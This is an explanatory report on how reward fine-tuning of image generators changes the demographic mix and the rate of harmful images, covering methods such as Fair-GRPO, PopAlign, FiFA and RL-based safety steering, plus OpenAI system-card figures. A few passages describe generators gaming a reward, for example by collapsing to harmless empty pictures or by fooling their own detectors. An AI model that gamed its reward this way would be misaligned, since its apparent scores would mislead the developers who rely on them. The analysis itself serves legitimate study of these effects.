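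A more practical drawback of a fixed preference for women is that it doesn't adapt to the prompt. A preference that multiplied the ratio of women to men by five would raise the share of women in a generator's images of doctors from 10% to 36%, but it would also raise their share in images of nurses from 90% to 98%. It could also interfere with explicit requests. If the base model drew a woman for 1% of prompts asking for a man, the tuned model would do so for about 5%.

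### Scoring a batch for its mix of people

Rewarding a whole batch avoids this problem, because the reward then favours whichever groups are missing for that prompt. Zhang and colleagues generated 16 images for each prompt, used a classifier to sort the people into four skin tones, and gave the batch this reward:

reward = −√Σ(share of each skin tone − 1/4)²

The reward for a batch of 16 images reaches its maximum, zero, when the batch has four images of each skin tone. If the split is 12, 2, 1 and 1, the reward is −0.58. Replacing one of the 12 with an image of a tone that appears only once raises the reward to −0.51.

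For training prompts, they used automatic captions of 240 million Pinterest images of people. They removed captions that mentioned race or ethnicity so that the reward would not penalise the generator for following such prompts.

The team trained one version of Stable Diffusion 2 on this reward alone and another on this reward together with ImageReward and a reward for drawing two requested objects together. In the joint run, each reward had its own prompts, and the team updated the generator on each reward in turn.

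| Reward used in training | ImageReward score | Distance from equal skin-tone shares |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.273 | 0.567 |
| ImageReward only | 0.783 | 0.659 |
| Skin-tone balance only | 0.093 | 0.479 |
| All three | 0.701 | 0.499 |

Training for balance alone lowered the ImageReward score below the base model's, but joint training did not. Zhang's team say the joint model reached over 80% of the performance of the models trained on one reward, but this compares final scores, which include what the base model could already do. Counting only improvements over the base model, joint training kept 84% of the gain in ImageReward, 77% of the gain in balance and 66% of the gain in drawing objects together. The drop in ImageReward from 0.783 when training on it alone to 0.701 in joint training is not due only to the balance reward, because joint training also optimized the object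 reward.

A large imbalance remained. If one skin tone dominated and the other three were equally common, the dominant tone's share would have fallen from 74% to 66% after training for balance alone and to 68% after joint training.

The gain may be modest partly because all 16 images receive the same reward. In a batch with 12 light-skinned people and one dark-skinned person, the algorithm encourages or discourages all the images together. It has to compare many batches to learn which images helped.

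### Giving individual images credit for balance

In *HoloFair*, Chen and colleagues solve this with Fair-GRPO, which gives each image a reward based on how common its group is in the batch. For a batch of N images, n of which show the same group, the basic reward is

log((N − n) / n)

In a batch of 16 men and four women, each image of a woman gets a reward of 1.39 and each image of a man gets −1.39. With more than two groups, the team subtracted the average reward across the groups so that a balanced batch would get zero. They used 20 images per prompt and added up the rewards for two genders, three age groups and five racial categories.

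On neutral prompts, Fair-GRPO brought the gender split in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's images almost exactly to 50/50 and made race and age more varied. Results were mixed for prompts that described the person's character or status. The less common gender's share rose from 2.5% to 9% for "intelligent" and from 0.5% to 9% for "aggressive", but it fell from 27% to 21% for "professional" and from 8% to 5.5% for "successful". (These shares are calculated from the paper's entropy values, which don't show which gender was less common.) With about 1,000 images per word, chance alone would rarely produce a fall as large as the one for "professional".

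Chen's team used the same classifiers to train the generator and to measure its demographic balance. The generator could therefore have learned to get the right labels from the classifiers without changing the people in its images as much as the results suggest.

A test by another team is less favourable to Fair-GRPO. In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) adapted Fair-GRPO's counting reward and compared it with their own method, MultiMaxPO. They trained with CLIP-based labels, then also measured the results with FairFace and a vision-language model, neither of which they used in training. The table gives FairFace's labels, in percent, for images of 200 occupations not in the training prompts.

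| Generator | White | Black | Asian | Indian | Latino |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 56.6 | 3.4 | 10.4 | 5.7 | 23.8 |
| Tuned with the counting reward | 47.7 | 6.8 | 11.6 | 7.9 | 26.1 |
| Tuned with MultiMaxPO | 27.2 | 8.4 | 19.1 | 14.3 | 31.0 |

The counting reward improved the balance, though much less than MultiMaxPO. Onoda and colleagues had a competing method to promote and used different labels and a smaller batch, so their test is not a neutral replication. It does show that the counting approach can work outside the team that proposed it.

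MultiMaxPO gives a set of images one score per group, equal to the highest score that any image in the set receives for that group, and adds these up:

set score = Σ over groups of (highest score for that group in the set)

An image receives credit only if it raises the highest score for a demographic group. If one image scores 0.6 for "Black" and the next highest scores 0.1, the first receives 0.5 for that group and the others receive nothing. The team averages this credit over many smaller sets drawn from a batch of 16 images.

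The reason this favours rare groups is easiest to see if each image clearly belongs to one group. For a set of k images, the expected number of groups that appear is

Σ [1 − (1 − q)^k]

where q is a group's share of the generator's output. The sum is greatest when all the shares are equal. With k = 5, adding one percentage point to a group with a 5% share raises its term by about 0.04, but adding a point to a group with an 80% share raises its term by only 0.00007. With k = 1, the sum is always 1 whatever the shares are, so scoring images one at a time gives no reason to balance them.

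Improving the balance didn't reduce automatic quality scores. PickScore rose slightly, from 0.784 to 0.793 on the scale Onoda's team use, and the CLIP measure of prompt match rose from 0.222 to 0.225. The team did not have people judge the images. The increases for Indian and Latino people are less certain than the others, because the three classifiers agreed on only 14% to 26% of the images that FairFace put in those two groups.

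Neither team combined its balance reward with a preference reward in these fairness experiments. Their results show that a developer can train a generator towards balance, but later tuning on PickScore or HPSv2 could reverse the gain. Zhang's joint training is better evidence on whether a generator can stay balanced during preference tuning, though its effect on balance was smaller.

### Balanced overall, skewed for each occupation

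The shares in the table combine all 200 occupations, so they can look balanced even if most occupations are not. A perfectly balanced generator would show all five racial groups in 86% of batches of 16 images. After tuning with MultiMaxPO, only 19% of the occupations had a batch with all five groups, compared with 9% before. A user who asks for 16 pictures of an accountant will usually still find at least one group missing.

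The gender results show why the choice of training prompts matters. Onoda's team trained a second generator, FLUX.1-dev, on neutral prompts such as "a photo of the face of a person". The base model drew 91% women for these prompts but 65% men for the occupations in the test. The reward therefore pushed the generator towards men during training, although balancing the test images required more women. MultiMaxPO left the share of men in the test images at 65%, and the counting reward raised it to 71%.

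Training on other occupations worked better. With MultiMaxPO, the larger gender's share fell to about 60%, even though none of the training occupations appeared in the test. A similar mismatch might explain why Fair-GRPO made "professional" and "successful" people less balanced, since Chen's team also trained on neutral prompts, but they did not test this.

Training for balance can also worsen it when there is little imbalance to correct. Based on FairFace classifications, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew the more common gender 59% of the time for the tested occupations. Training for gender balance with the counting reward raised this to 70%, while MultiMaxPO left it at about 60%. A developer would need to test the prompts that users write, because balanced results for "a person" are weak evidence of balance for "a manager".

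### Finding groups that the generator never draws

Batch rewards can reinforce only what the generator produces. A group that makes up 1% of the generator's images will appear in about 15% of batches of 16, and the other batches will contain no example to reward. If the group's share is effectively zero, training has essentially no examples to reinforce.

In *PopAlign*, Li, Singh and Grover (2024) found this problem in SDXL, which showed women in six of 100 images of a doctor and none of 100 images of an engineer. The model could still draw a female engineer when prompted to, and PopAlign uses that ability.

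For each neutral prompt, the method creates a winning set of images from versions of the prompt that name a gender or race, such as "Asian male engineer" and "female engineer", and a losing set from the neutral prompt itself. A classifier discards images in which the person doesn't match the request or can't be identified. Training then treats both sets as answers to the neutral prompt, so the generator learns to produce the varied set even when the prompt doesn't name a gender or race.

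Li's team start from DPO, but replace the preference between two images with a preference between two sets. To avoid processing whole sets at once, they break the objective into a separate term for each image. For an image x, the term depends on

d = log(p_tuned(x) / p_base(x)) − μ

where μ is the average logarithm across the training batch. Training raises d for images from winning sets and lowers it for images from losing sets. A penalty strength, as in DPO, limits how far the generator moves from the base model.

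PopAlign used 300 prompts for training and 100 others for testing with DeepFace. The distance from equal gender shares fell from 0.417 to 0.184, equivalent to moving from about 80/20 to 63/37. Across six racial groups, the distance fell from 0.666 to 0.258, equivalent to the largest group's share falling from 77% to 40% if the other five were equal. Human raters who compared sets of five images generally judged PopAlign's sets fairer and similar in quality.

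Training SDXL only on the winning sets worked less well than PopAlign. It reduced the gender and race distances to 0.307 and 0.471, but the HPSv2 score dropped from 25.2 to 21.6, compared with 25.9 for PopAlign. Learning from the losing sets therefore seems to help preserve quality as well as balance.

PopAlign also worked on a version of SDXL that another team had already tuned with Diffusion-DPO. It lowered the gender distance from 0.294 to 0.189 and the race distance from 0.642 to 0.331, but the HPSv2 score also fell from 34.6 to 33.2. A developer could therefore improve the balance after preference tuning and keep most of the gain in quality.

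In the same comparison, the version tuned with Diffusion-DPO was closer to gender balance than the original SDXL even before PopAlign (71/29 instead of 80/20). This complicates the evidence on drift, because *Neutral Reward Filtering* found that preference tuning reduced gender entropy on SDXL. The prompts and preference data may explain the difference. DeepFace also tends to label generated women as men, so the measured balance could have improved if preference tuning made that error less common.

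General methods for increasing variety are a poor substitute for specifying which demographic groups to balance. Li's team tested one such method, CADS, which makes the generator follow the prompt less strictly in the early denoising steps. It lowered the race distance only from 0.666 to 0.641, and the HPSv2 score fell to 21.5. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* reports high rewards with preserved diversity, partly by training on stored earlier images as well as new ones. But the method has no demographic target, and images with varied poses and backgrounds can still all show people from the same demographic group.

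### How much balance costs

PopAlign's settings can be adjusted to trade image quality against demographic balance. A stronger penalty for diverging from the base model improved the images but made the demographic mix less balanced. Shifting μ towards the winning images lowered the gender distance to 0.170 and the race distance to 0.222, but HPSv2 fell from 25.9 to 23.7 and the CLIP score for prompt match fell from 28.2 to 26.4. Shifting μ towards the losing images made training fail.

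On ordinary user prompts from Pick-a-Pic, PopAlign lowered SDXL's HPSv2 score from 36.2 to 35.4 and left its PickScore unchanged at 21.9. These small differences are reassuring, but both scorers have demographic preferences. If a scorer favours a group that training made less common, its scores will fall even if image quality stays the same, while a preference for a group that became more common can hide a real loss of quality. Ratings within each group would separate changes in quality from the effect of these preferences.

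### Prompts that already describe the person

A generator that varies people when the prompt doesn't describe them should still follow prompts that do. Li and colleagues tested this by adding words such as "female" and "Asian" to prompts and checking the images with a classifier. The original SDXL drew the requested gender and race in 99.8% of images. PopAlign did so in 98.0%, which is still high but means ten times as many failures. Simple training on the winning sets did worse, at 95.1%.

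Onoda's team tested for a different side effect, whether training made the generator add people to pictures of objects, animals and empty rooms. People did not appear more often after training. They were in 1.6% of those images, compared with 2.2% before. That result doesn't show whether a prompt for a Black woman would still produce an image of one.

Some prompts imply a group without naming it. Li's team left out prompts such as "the president of the United States in the 1800s", for which equal shares would misrepresent history. A developer who tunes a public generator can't avoid such prompts, because users will write them. Someone has to decide which prompts count as neutral and what mix each one should produce.

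In all the experiments with batch or set rewards, the researchers aimed for equal shares of the groups their classifiers could label. A generator could score well on Chen's or Onoda's test while almost never drawing Middle Eastern people, because Chen's team merged them with Latino people into "Others" and Onoda's team left them out. All three teams used two gender categories.

Fair-GRPO can also accept other targets. If p is the desired share of a group, its basic reward becomes

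log(N × p / n)

With a target of 30% and a batch of 20 images, the generator should draw the group six times. If it draws the group only three times, each of those images gets a reward of 0.69, and if it does so 12 times, each gets −0.69. Chen and colleagues give this formula but trained only for equal shares. A developer could instead set targets from labour statistics for "a doctor" and from historical records for a 19th-century president, but would have to do this for each prompt.

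## How reward fine-tuning raises or lowers the rate of harmful images

Two research teams found more harmful images after Stable Diffusion models were tuned on Pick-a-Pic. One measured an increase of about one percentage point, and the other probably found about 30 points. Choosing the training data more carefully reversed the effect. A reward that penalises unsafe images roughly halved their rate on prompts that tend to produce them. None of these experiments measured whether the mix of people in the pictures changed.

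### A small rise across many prompts

Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, introduced Diffusion-KTO, which trains a generator on likes and dislikes of single images instead of pairs. They counted a Pick-a-Pic image as liked if a user had preferred it at least once and as disliked otherwise, which gave 237,530 liked and 690,538 disliked images. At each denoising step, training tries to increase

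σ( ± [ β log( p_tuned / p_base ) − reference ] )

The sign is plus for a liked image and minus for a disliked one. The reference estimates how far the generator has already moved from the base model. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, so images the generator has already learned to favour or avoid have little further effect.

The team tested safety by running a CLIP-based NSFW classifier on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two tuned versions of it. The table gives the share of images flagged.

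| Test prompts | Base model | Diffusion-KTO | Diffusion-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 4.4% | 5.4% | 5.8% |
| HPSv2 (safer prompts) | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

DPO raised the rate of unsafe images by about 30% in relative terms on both sets of prompts. Under the formula for KL-penalised training, a reward advantage of only about 0.3β for unsafe images would produce that rise.

Li and colleagues don't report how many images they checked. Their other tests on Pick-a-Pic prompts used 2,500 images per model. If this test did too, the margin of error on a difference would be about ±1.2 points, so DPO's rise of 1.4 points would be just distinguishable from chance, but Diffusion-KTO's rise of 1.0 would not. The rise on HPSv2 prompts is even less certain. If the team made one image for each of the 3,500 prompts, that rise would amount to about ten extra flagged images.

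Better prompt-following could explain part of the rise on Pick-a-Pic, because some of its test prompts are suggestive. It is less likely to explain the rise on HPSv2, whose creators filtered out inappropriate prompts.

The DPO result also bears on whether users preferred the sexual images in Pick-a-Pic, which audits of the dataset left open. DPO learns only from differences between the images in a pair, so if the rise in sexual images is real, it would suggest that sexual images beat non-sexual ones more often than they lost, though perhaps for reasons other than their sexual content, such as better image quality.

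Diffusion-KTO could raise the rate of harmful images even if harmful content is equally common among liked and disliked images. Liked images make up 80% of its training examples, so training would still make that content more likely overall. However, the measured increase was no larger than with DPO.

### A larger rise on prompts about women

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested a narrower set of prompts in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They compared SDXL with a public version that another team had tuned with Diffusion-DPO on the full Pick-a-Pic dataset. Each model made 200 images for each of three prompts: "a woman standing", "a beautiful woman" and "a hot girl". Three of the authors judged whether each image contained nudity, vulgarity or any other harmful content, and the majority decided its label.

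Yang and colleagues report that tuning increased the rate of harmful images by at least 30% for all three prompts. They don't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase, and their bar chart, whose axis runs to 80%, has no labels giving the exact rates. Percentage points seem more likely. A relative increase of 30% would raise a 10% rate to 13%, and with 200 images per model, the margin of error on that difference is about ±6 points, so the team would have had little reason to call it a clear demonstration. An increase of 30 points would be far outside the margin of error at any starting rate.

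If the increase is relative, the two experiments agree almost exactly, since DPO also raised the flagged rate by about 30% in the test by Li and colleagues. If it is in percentage points, the increase on these prompts is more than 20 times as large as the 1.4-point increase on Pick-a-Pic prompts.

The two results would be compatible even with that difference, because Li's team averaged over prompts of all kinds, including landscapes, animals and objects, which rarely produce sexual images before or after tuning. If one prompt in 20 behaved like the three about women and the rest didn't change, a 30-point rise on those prompts would raise the average by 1.5 points. But Yang and colleagues chose their prompts because "woman" and "girl" are frequent in Pick-a-Pic. If such prompts make up much more than a twentieth of the test set, the rise on them for Stable Diffusion 1.5 must have been smaller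 than 30 points, or the classifier must have missed many of the images.

Both are possible. SDXL is larger and newer than Stable Diffusion 1.5 and may respond differently to the same preference data. Also, people counted anything harmful in one test, while an automatic classifier looked for NSFW content in the other. Such classifiers often disagree with people. The human labels could also be biased, because the authors did the labelling themselves and don't report whether they knew which model had made each image.

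Both DPO models are public, so a researcher could distinguish between these explanations by running the three prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its DPO version, then labelling the images both ways. Repeating the prompts with men in place of women would show whether the effect is specific to women. A stronger effect for women would be consistent with the noise-optimisation experiment with PickScore.

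### Training on 5,000 comparisons instead of 850,000

Yang and colleagues' remedy, FiFA, selects a small part of the preference data. It gives each pair of images A and B an importance score:

importance = |r(A) − r(B)| + α × prompt quality + γ × log(distance to similar prompts)

The first term is the gap between the two images' PickScores. A wide gap suggests that most people would agree on the better image, so the recorded choice is less likely to be noise. The second term uses a rating of the prompt from 0 to 10 by GPT-3.5, which was told to give unsafe prompts a zero. The third term favours prompts that differ from the others in the dataset. The team set both α and γ to 0.5, limited how many pairs could come from the same prompt, and kept the 5,000 pairs with the highest scores.

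For the three prompts about women, SDXL tuned on these FiFA pairs produced fewer harmful images than the original SDXL and less than half as many as the version tuned on all the data. Image quality didn't suffer, with the average PickScore on Pick-a-Pic test prompts rising from 22.23 to 22.76, compared with 22.73 for the full-data version. Human raters preferred the FiFA version's images 54.8% of the time and the full-data version's 37.0%, and rated the rest as ties.

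Scoring an unsafe prompt zero doesn't exclude its image pair from selection. With α at 0.5, the pair falls four points behind one whose prompt scored 8, but a wide enough gap between its images could make up the difference. Pairs with wide gaps also tend to have poor prompts. The average prompt quality was 6.81 in the full dataset but 5.71 when the team selected pairs by gap alone. A developer who selected this way might therefore train on a larger share of unsafe prompts than the original data contained. Adding the quality term at 0.5 raised the average to 7.84.

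### Which part of the filter reduced harm

Yang and colleagues attribute the drop in harmful images to the prompt-quality term. That is plausible, but they measured the separate effects of the components only on PickScore, not on harm. Other differences between the two tuned models could also have contributed.

The most obvious explanation is the amount of training. The version tuned on all the data trained for 1,000 steps and the FiFA version for 100, so the FiFA version had fewer steps in which to become more likely to produce harmful images. Shorter training could explain why its rate of harmful images didn't rise, but not why the rate fell below the base model's. The FiFA version also gained just as much in PickScore, so it had learned something from the data.

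The quality term may also have reduced harmful images by removing short prompts. GPT-3.5 was told to mark down prompts that were too simple, and it gave "A man with a hat" only 3 out of 10. Short prompts about women would probably score low for the same reason. In Pick-a-Pic, some such prompts had produced sexualised pictures that users hadn't asked for. A filter based only on prompts can't identify these pictures as unsafe, but it could remove many of them by discarding short prompts. The three prompts in the harm test were all short, so their results were the most likely to improve.

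The team could train SDXL for 100 steps on each of several sets of 5,000 pairs: one chosen at random, one by score gap alone, one by prompt quality alone, and one filtered only to remove unsafe prompts. Counting the harmful images from each version would show how much each factor contributed. A filter that also checked the images would address the problem more directly, but it would make the same errors as the classifier it used.

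### Turning a classifier into a reward

Filtering removes the reasons for a generator to learn unsafe content. A developer can also train the generator to avoid it, by using a classifier's output as a negative reward:

reward = −(estimated probability that the image is unsafe)

In 2023, Clark and colleagues showed that DRaFT could use an object detector as a reward to train Stable Diffusion to leave an object out of its pictures. Training changes the generator's weights to lower the detector's confidence that the object is there. A differentiable NSFW classifier can replace the detector.

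Under the KL-penalised formula, lowering the rate of unsafe images from 4.4% to about 0.5% takes a penalty of 2.3β on unsafe images. If the developer also trains on a preference reward that favours unsafe images by 0.3β, the penalty must rise to 2.6β to reach the same rate. Clark's team combined rewards another way, by training a small set of added weights for each reward and then adding the sets together. In principle, a developer could train the safety weights once and add them to a generator tuned for preference.

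A generator fine-tuned only on a safety reward can earn a high score by ignoring the prompt and producing a harmless picture, such as an empty field. Clark and colleagues found that generators trained for too long on an aesthetic reward collapsed to very similar high-reward images, and a safety reward provides even less incentive to make images interesting. Fine-tuning for safety therefore needs a KL penalty or additional rewards for image quality and prompt match.

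Training can also leave unsafe images that the classifier misses. Suppose 4.4% of images are unsafe and the classifier detects four-fifths of them. If training removed only those, the rate measured by the classifier would fall to zero, but about 0.9% of the images would still be unsafe. A fair test therefore needs people or a classifier that wasn't used in training.

Likes and dislikes could serve the same purpose as a classifier score. To show that Diffusion-KTO can learn an arbitrary preference, Li and colleagues labelled reddened copies of images as liked and the originals as disliked. The generator learned to make redder pictures with little change in content. Labelling safe images as liked and unsafe ones as disliked would apply the same method to safety, though redness is a much simpler property.

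### Steering away from unsafe images

*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) uses a safety reward to train a small network, with fewer than a million weights, that monitors the denoising process and corrects it when the image seems to be becoming unsafe. The generator's own weights stay fixed, so this isn't strictly reward fine-tuning, but designing the reward would pose the same problems in either case.

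With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0, the steering network intervenes at every fifth step of the 50-step denoising process. A second small network estimates from the unfinished picture how unsafe the final one will be. The generator then predicts the noise separately for the user's prompt, for no prompt, and for a prompt that names unsafe content. Comparing these predictions shows which parts of the user's prompt's influence point in the same direction as the unsafe content. The steering network subtracts those parts, scaled by a strength it sets between 0 and 1. At strength 0, denoising continues as usual.

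The steering network receives a reward after each intervention and another for the finished image:

step reward = w × (fall in unsafe score) − cost of intervening − distance from the original path

final reward = beauty − unsafe score + 0.5 × prompt match

The weight w grows from 0.1 to 1 as the picture becomes clearer. The LAION aesthetic score measures beauty, and the CLIP score measures how well the picture matches the prompt. The unsafe score combines NudeNet, which detects nudity, with OpenAI's Moderation API, which covers more kinds of harm.

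The weights in the final reward look risky because beauty and safety both have a weight of 1, but the LAION predictor usually scores beauty from 1 to 10, while the unsafe score runs from 0 to 1. Unless Han and Lee rescaled the beauty score, one extra point of beauty would count as much as turning a certainly unsafe image into a certainly safe one. In practice, most of the reduction in unsafe images seems to come from the step rewards. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, removing them raised the share of unsafe images from 19% to 31%. Removing the final reward instead raised it to 22% and made image quality clearly worse.

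Han and Lee trained on 1,400 prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and 1,400 harmless captions from COCO, a set of everyday photographs. They then tested on 647 other I2P prompts. The table's first two result columns count images whose combined score is above 0.5. The last two use Q16, a classifier not used in training.

| Generator | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Q16, before | Q16, after |
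|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 41% | 21% | 43% | 20% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 42% | 19% | 44% | 18% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 44% | 23% | 45% | 22% |

(For Stable Diffusion 1.5 after steering, the main results give 21% and the comparison of reward designs gives 19%.)

The Q16 results are good evidence that the images became safer and that the network didn't merely learn to fool its own detectors. But about a fifth of the images were still unsafe, so a user who generated several from such prompts would soon see an unsafe one. Intervening more often helps a little. Intervening at every step lowered the rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 17% but took twice as long, whereas intervening at every sixth step left it at 34%.

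On these prompts, reinforcement learning improved safety little more than simpler methods did. SAFREE, a safeguard that needs no training, had harmful-image rates of 21%, 20% and 23% on the three generators. Under Q16, the rate for Han and Lee's method was three or four points lower than SAFREE's on the two older generators and no lower on Stable Diffusion 3.0. With 647 images, gaps of that size are within the margin of error. Han and Lee report a significant advantage on all three generators, but their test used the same unsafe score as training. Their method also produced better images than SAFREE on all three generators, by the standard measure of realism.

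### Violence, hate and self-harm

The experiments on Pick-a-Pic reveal little about harm other than sexual content. Li and colleagues used an NSFW classifier, and Yang's team would have counted violent images but used prompts that were unlikely to produce any. Han and Lee give results for seven categories of prompt. These are the percentages of unsafe images before and after steering:

| Prompt category | SD 1.5, before | SD 1.5, after | SD 3.0, before | SD 3.0, after |
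|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 44 | 19 | 45 | 21 |
| Violence | 45 | 21 | 47 | 22 |
| Self-harm | 40 | 18 | 41 | 19 |
| Harassment | 36 | 17 | 39 | 18 |
| Hate | 41 | 22 | 43 | 24 |
| Illegal activity | 33 | 15 | 34 | 16 |
| Shocking content | 54 | 23 | 56 | 25 |

The rate fell by more than half in every category except hate, where it fell by slightly less. These results don't show that the method works as well for violence and self-harm as for nudity, because the categories describe the prompts rather than what the detectors found in the images. A violent prompt can produce an image that the detectors flag for nudity, and removing that image would count in the table as a success against violence.

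The combined score also makes violent and hateful images harder to count. NudeNet contributes 40% of it and the Moderation API 60%, so an image without nudity passes the 0.5 threshold only if its API score is above 0.83. Han and Lee also list a text-moderation version of the API but don't explain how they used it to score images. Q16 covers a wider range of harm and avoids both problems, but Han and Lee report its results only for all categories together.

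The figures for hate are the least reliable. Han and Lee had only 47 test prompts and describe making one image for each. No whole number of images out of 47 gives 41% or 22%, so they must have calculated these rates some other way. People would need to label the images by type of harm to establish whether hateful or violent content itself became rarer.

### Harmless pictures that change too

A safety reward can also damage harmless pictures. It might add clothes to a swimmer, blur a medical illustration or remove the people from a beach. Han and Lee included harmless captions in training so that the network would learn to leave such pictures alone, but they don't report how often it intervened on the 647 harmless captions they set aside for testing.

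General quality measures worsened moderately on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when generated images are statistically closer to real ones, rose from 14.43 to 15.76, and the average CLIP score for prompt match fell from 0.33 to 0.30. This average could have fallen because every image changed slightly or because a few were seriously damaged. If the test included unsafe prompts, part of the fall in prompt match would be desirable.

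The penalty for intervening is too weak to prevent unnecessary corrections. It is at most 0.001 per intervention, so a drop of 0.01 in the unsafe score is enough to offset it at any stage of denoising. Protecting harmless pictures therefore depends mostly on the penalty for moving away from the original path.

Training on disliked images carries a similar risk. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny diffusion model that generated points on a plane instead of pictures. They marked one cluster of points as desirable and a neighbouring one as undesirable, then compared training objectives. With the type of objective that DPO uses, the model avoided the undesirable cluster so strongly that it missed the desirable one as well. Diffusion-KTO's S-shaped curve better balanced avoiding one cluster with generating the other. If image generators behave the same way, training one to avoid nudity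 could also make it avoid swimwear or bare arms.

### How a safety reward can change who appears

A safety reward could also reduce the share of women in pictures from neutral prompts. Suppose half of the people a generator draws are women, and 20% of the pictures of women and 2% of the pictures of men are sexualised. A very strong penalty based on a perfectly accurate classifier would remove all the sexualised pictures. Under the KL-penalised formula, the remaining pictures keep their relative probabilities, so the share of women falls from 50% to 45%. In real training, the generator might instead learn to draw the same women without sexualising them, which would leave the share unchanged.

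A biased classifier could have a larger effect. Several NSFW classifiers flag pictures of women more readily than pictures of men, so a reward based on a continuous score would slightly penalise even ordinary pictures of women. If pictures of women always scored 0.2 higher than pictures of men, and the reward subtracted 5β times the score, pictures of women would receive 1β less reward. That would lower the share of women from 50% to 27%, even if none of the pictures were unsafe.

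Han and Lee's network starts from the generator's own picture and is penalized for moving away from it, which should limit such changes. But its final reward includes the LAION predictor and CLIP, which may have demographic biases of their own. Han and Lee did not measure perceived gender or race, and neither did Li's or Yang's team. *T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that tests generators for gender bias as well as for sexual, violent, hateful and other toxic images. Running it before and after safety training would show whether a generator had become safer partly by drawing fewer women.

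## What developers of deployed image generators disclose

To measure how reward fine-tuning changed a generator, researchers need the versions from before and after. Users of a commercial product get only the finished system, so the developer's documents are the main source on how the company trained it and whom it depicts. A small shift could reach a large audience. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with the company's products.

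OpenAI published detailed demographic shares for one generator in 2025. Its system cards for two later releases contain safety tests but no demographic shares, and they don't mention reward models. (A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's risks and the tests it ran.)

### OpenAI's demographic figures from 2025

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) covers 4o image generation, which the company added to ChatGPT in March 2025. OpenAI prompted both this generator and the older DALL·E 3 with neutral descriptions of individuals, such as "a doctor", and groups, such as three construction workers. It then used an automated evaluation to classify the people in the images by perceived gender, race and skin tone. The table gives the results for individuals.

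| People depicted | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 14% | 21% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% |
| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% |
| Indian | 0% | 2% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Dark skin | 0% | 12% |

The newer generator produced a more varied mix of people overall, but East Asian people became rarer. Their share also fell in pictures of groups, from 13% to 4%. The fourth skin-tone category, "very dark", was 0% for both generators.

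OpenAI prefers two other measures, which it calculates from 20 images per prompt. One is the percentage of prompts that produce more than one gender, race or skin tone. The other is entropy, scaled so that 0 means only one group appears and 1 means all groups appear equally often. For the gender of individuals, 4o image generation scored 46% on the first measure and 0.27 on the second.

These figures show that women are concentrated in the images for certain prompts, which can't be seen from their overall share. In 54% of the prompts, all 20 images showed the same gender. If every prompt had the overall split of 79% men and 21% women, that would happen only about 1% of the time, and the entropy would be 0.74.

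The first measure is also easy to satisfy, because one differing image in 20 is enough. If a classifier mislabelled 1% of images at random, a prompt that always produced men would count as mixed 18% of the time. OpenAI's discussion of bias doesn't give the classifier's error rate or the number of prompts, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

OpenAI doesn't specify a correct demographic mix, but it eventually wants images from neutral prompts to suit the user's location. It also tested whether the model adds demographic variety where history rules it out, using prompts such as "The founding fathers". The people in the images matched expectations 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3.

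These results don't isolate the effect of reward fine-tuning, because OpenAI compared two different products. DALL·E 3 is a diffusion model, while 4o image generation is autoregressive, meaning it builds an image piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. The addendum's bias results don't include an earlier version of 4o image generation.

OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation* credits "aggressive post-training" for some of the generator's abilities. Post-training can mean further training on selected examples as well as reward fine-tuning, so the phrase doesn't show that OpenAI used a reward model. In the addendum, OpenAI planned to reduce bias by adding more diverse examples to the post-training data, so it evidently expected post-training to affect who appears in its images.

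### Safety figures from the later cards

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) distinguishes the images the generator made from those that got past the filters. OpenAI used prompts designed to produce images that break its rules, so the rates of rule-breaking images are far higher than in ordinary use. It tested a standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons and can search the web before it generates an image.

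| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Broke the rules, before filtering | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Broke the rules and passed the filters | 0.9% | 0.8% |

OpenAI attributes the lower rate of harmful output in thinking mode to training, which taught that model to turn harmful requests into harmless pictures. Training can thus cut harmful output by two-thirds, but the filters leave almost no difference in the images users receive, so an outsider who counted only those images would conclude that the two modes were equally safe. The filters could also hide a rise in harmful output caused by reward fine-tuning.

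OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers two generators, Sunburst and Flare. Unsafe images got through in 1.09% of tests with Sunburst and 1.41% with Flare, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant. This card's figure for Images 2.0 is almost twice the one in the Images 2.0 card, so rates from different cards aren't comparable.

Sunburst's safeguards blocked 89.1% of the tests with sexual prompts, while 10.4% ended in a safe image and 0.52% in an unsafe one. OpenAI's definition of a blocked generation doesn't make clear whether the system stopped the prompt or the generator had already drawn an unsafe image, so readers can't tell from the table how often the generator itself produces sexual images. The card for Images 2.0 did report how often its generator produced harmful images overall.

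Neither card gives demographic shares or mentions preference data or reward models. The card for Images 2.5 lists material that users and human trainers "provide or generate" among the training data, which may or may not include records of which images people preferred. The omissions don't show that OpenAI stopped testing for bias, or that the mix of people in its images got worse. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* summarises the card for the newest version, Images 2.6, as covering capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance, but the summary doesn't make clear whether the card includes demographic tests.

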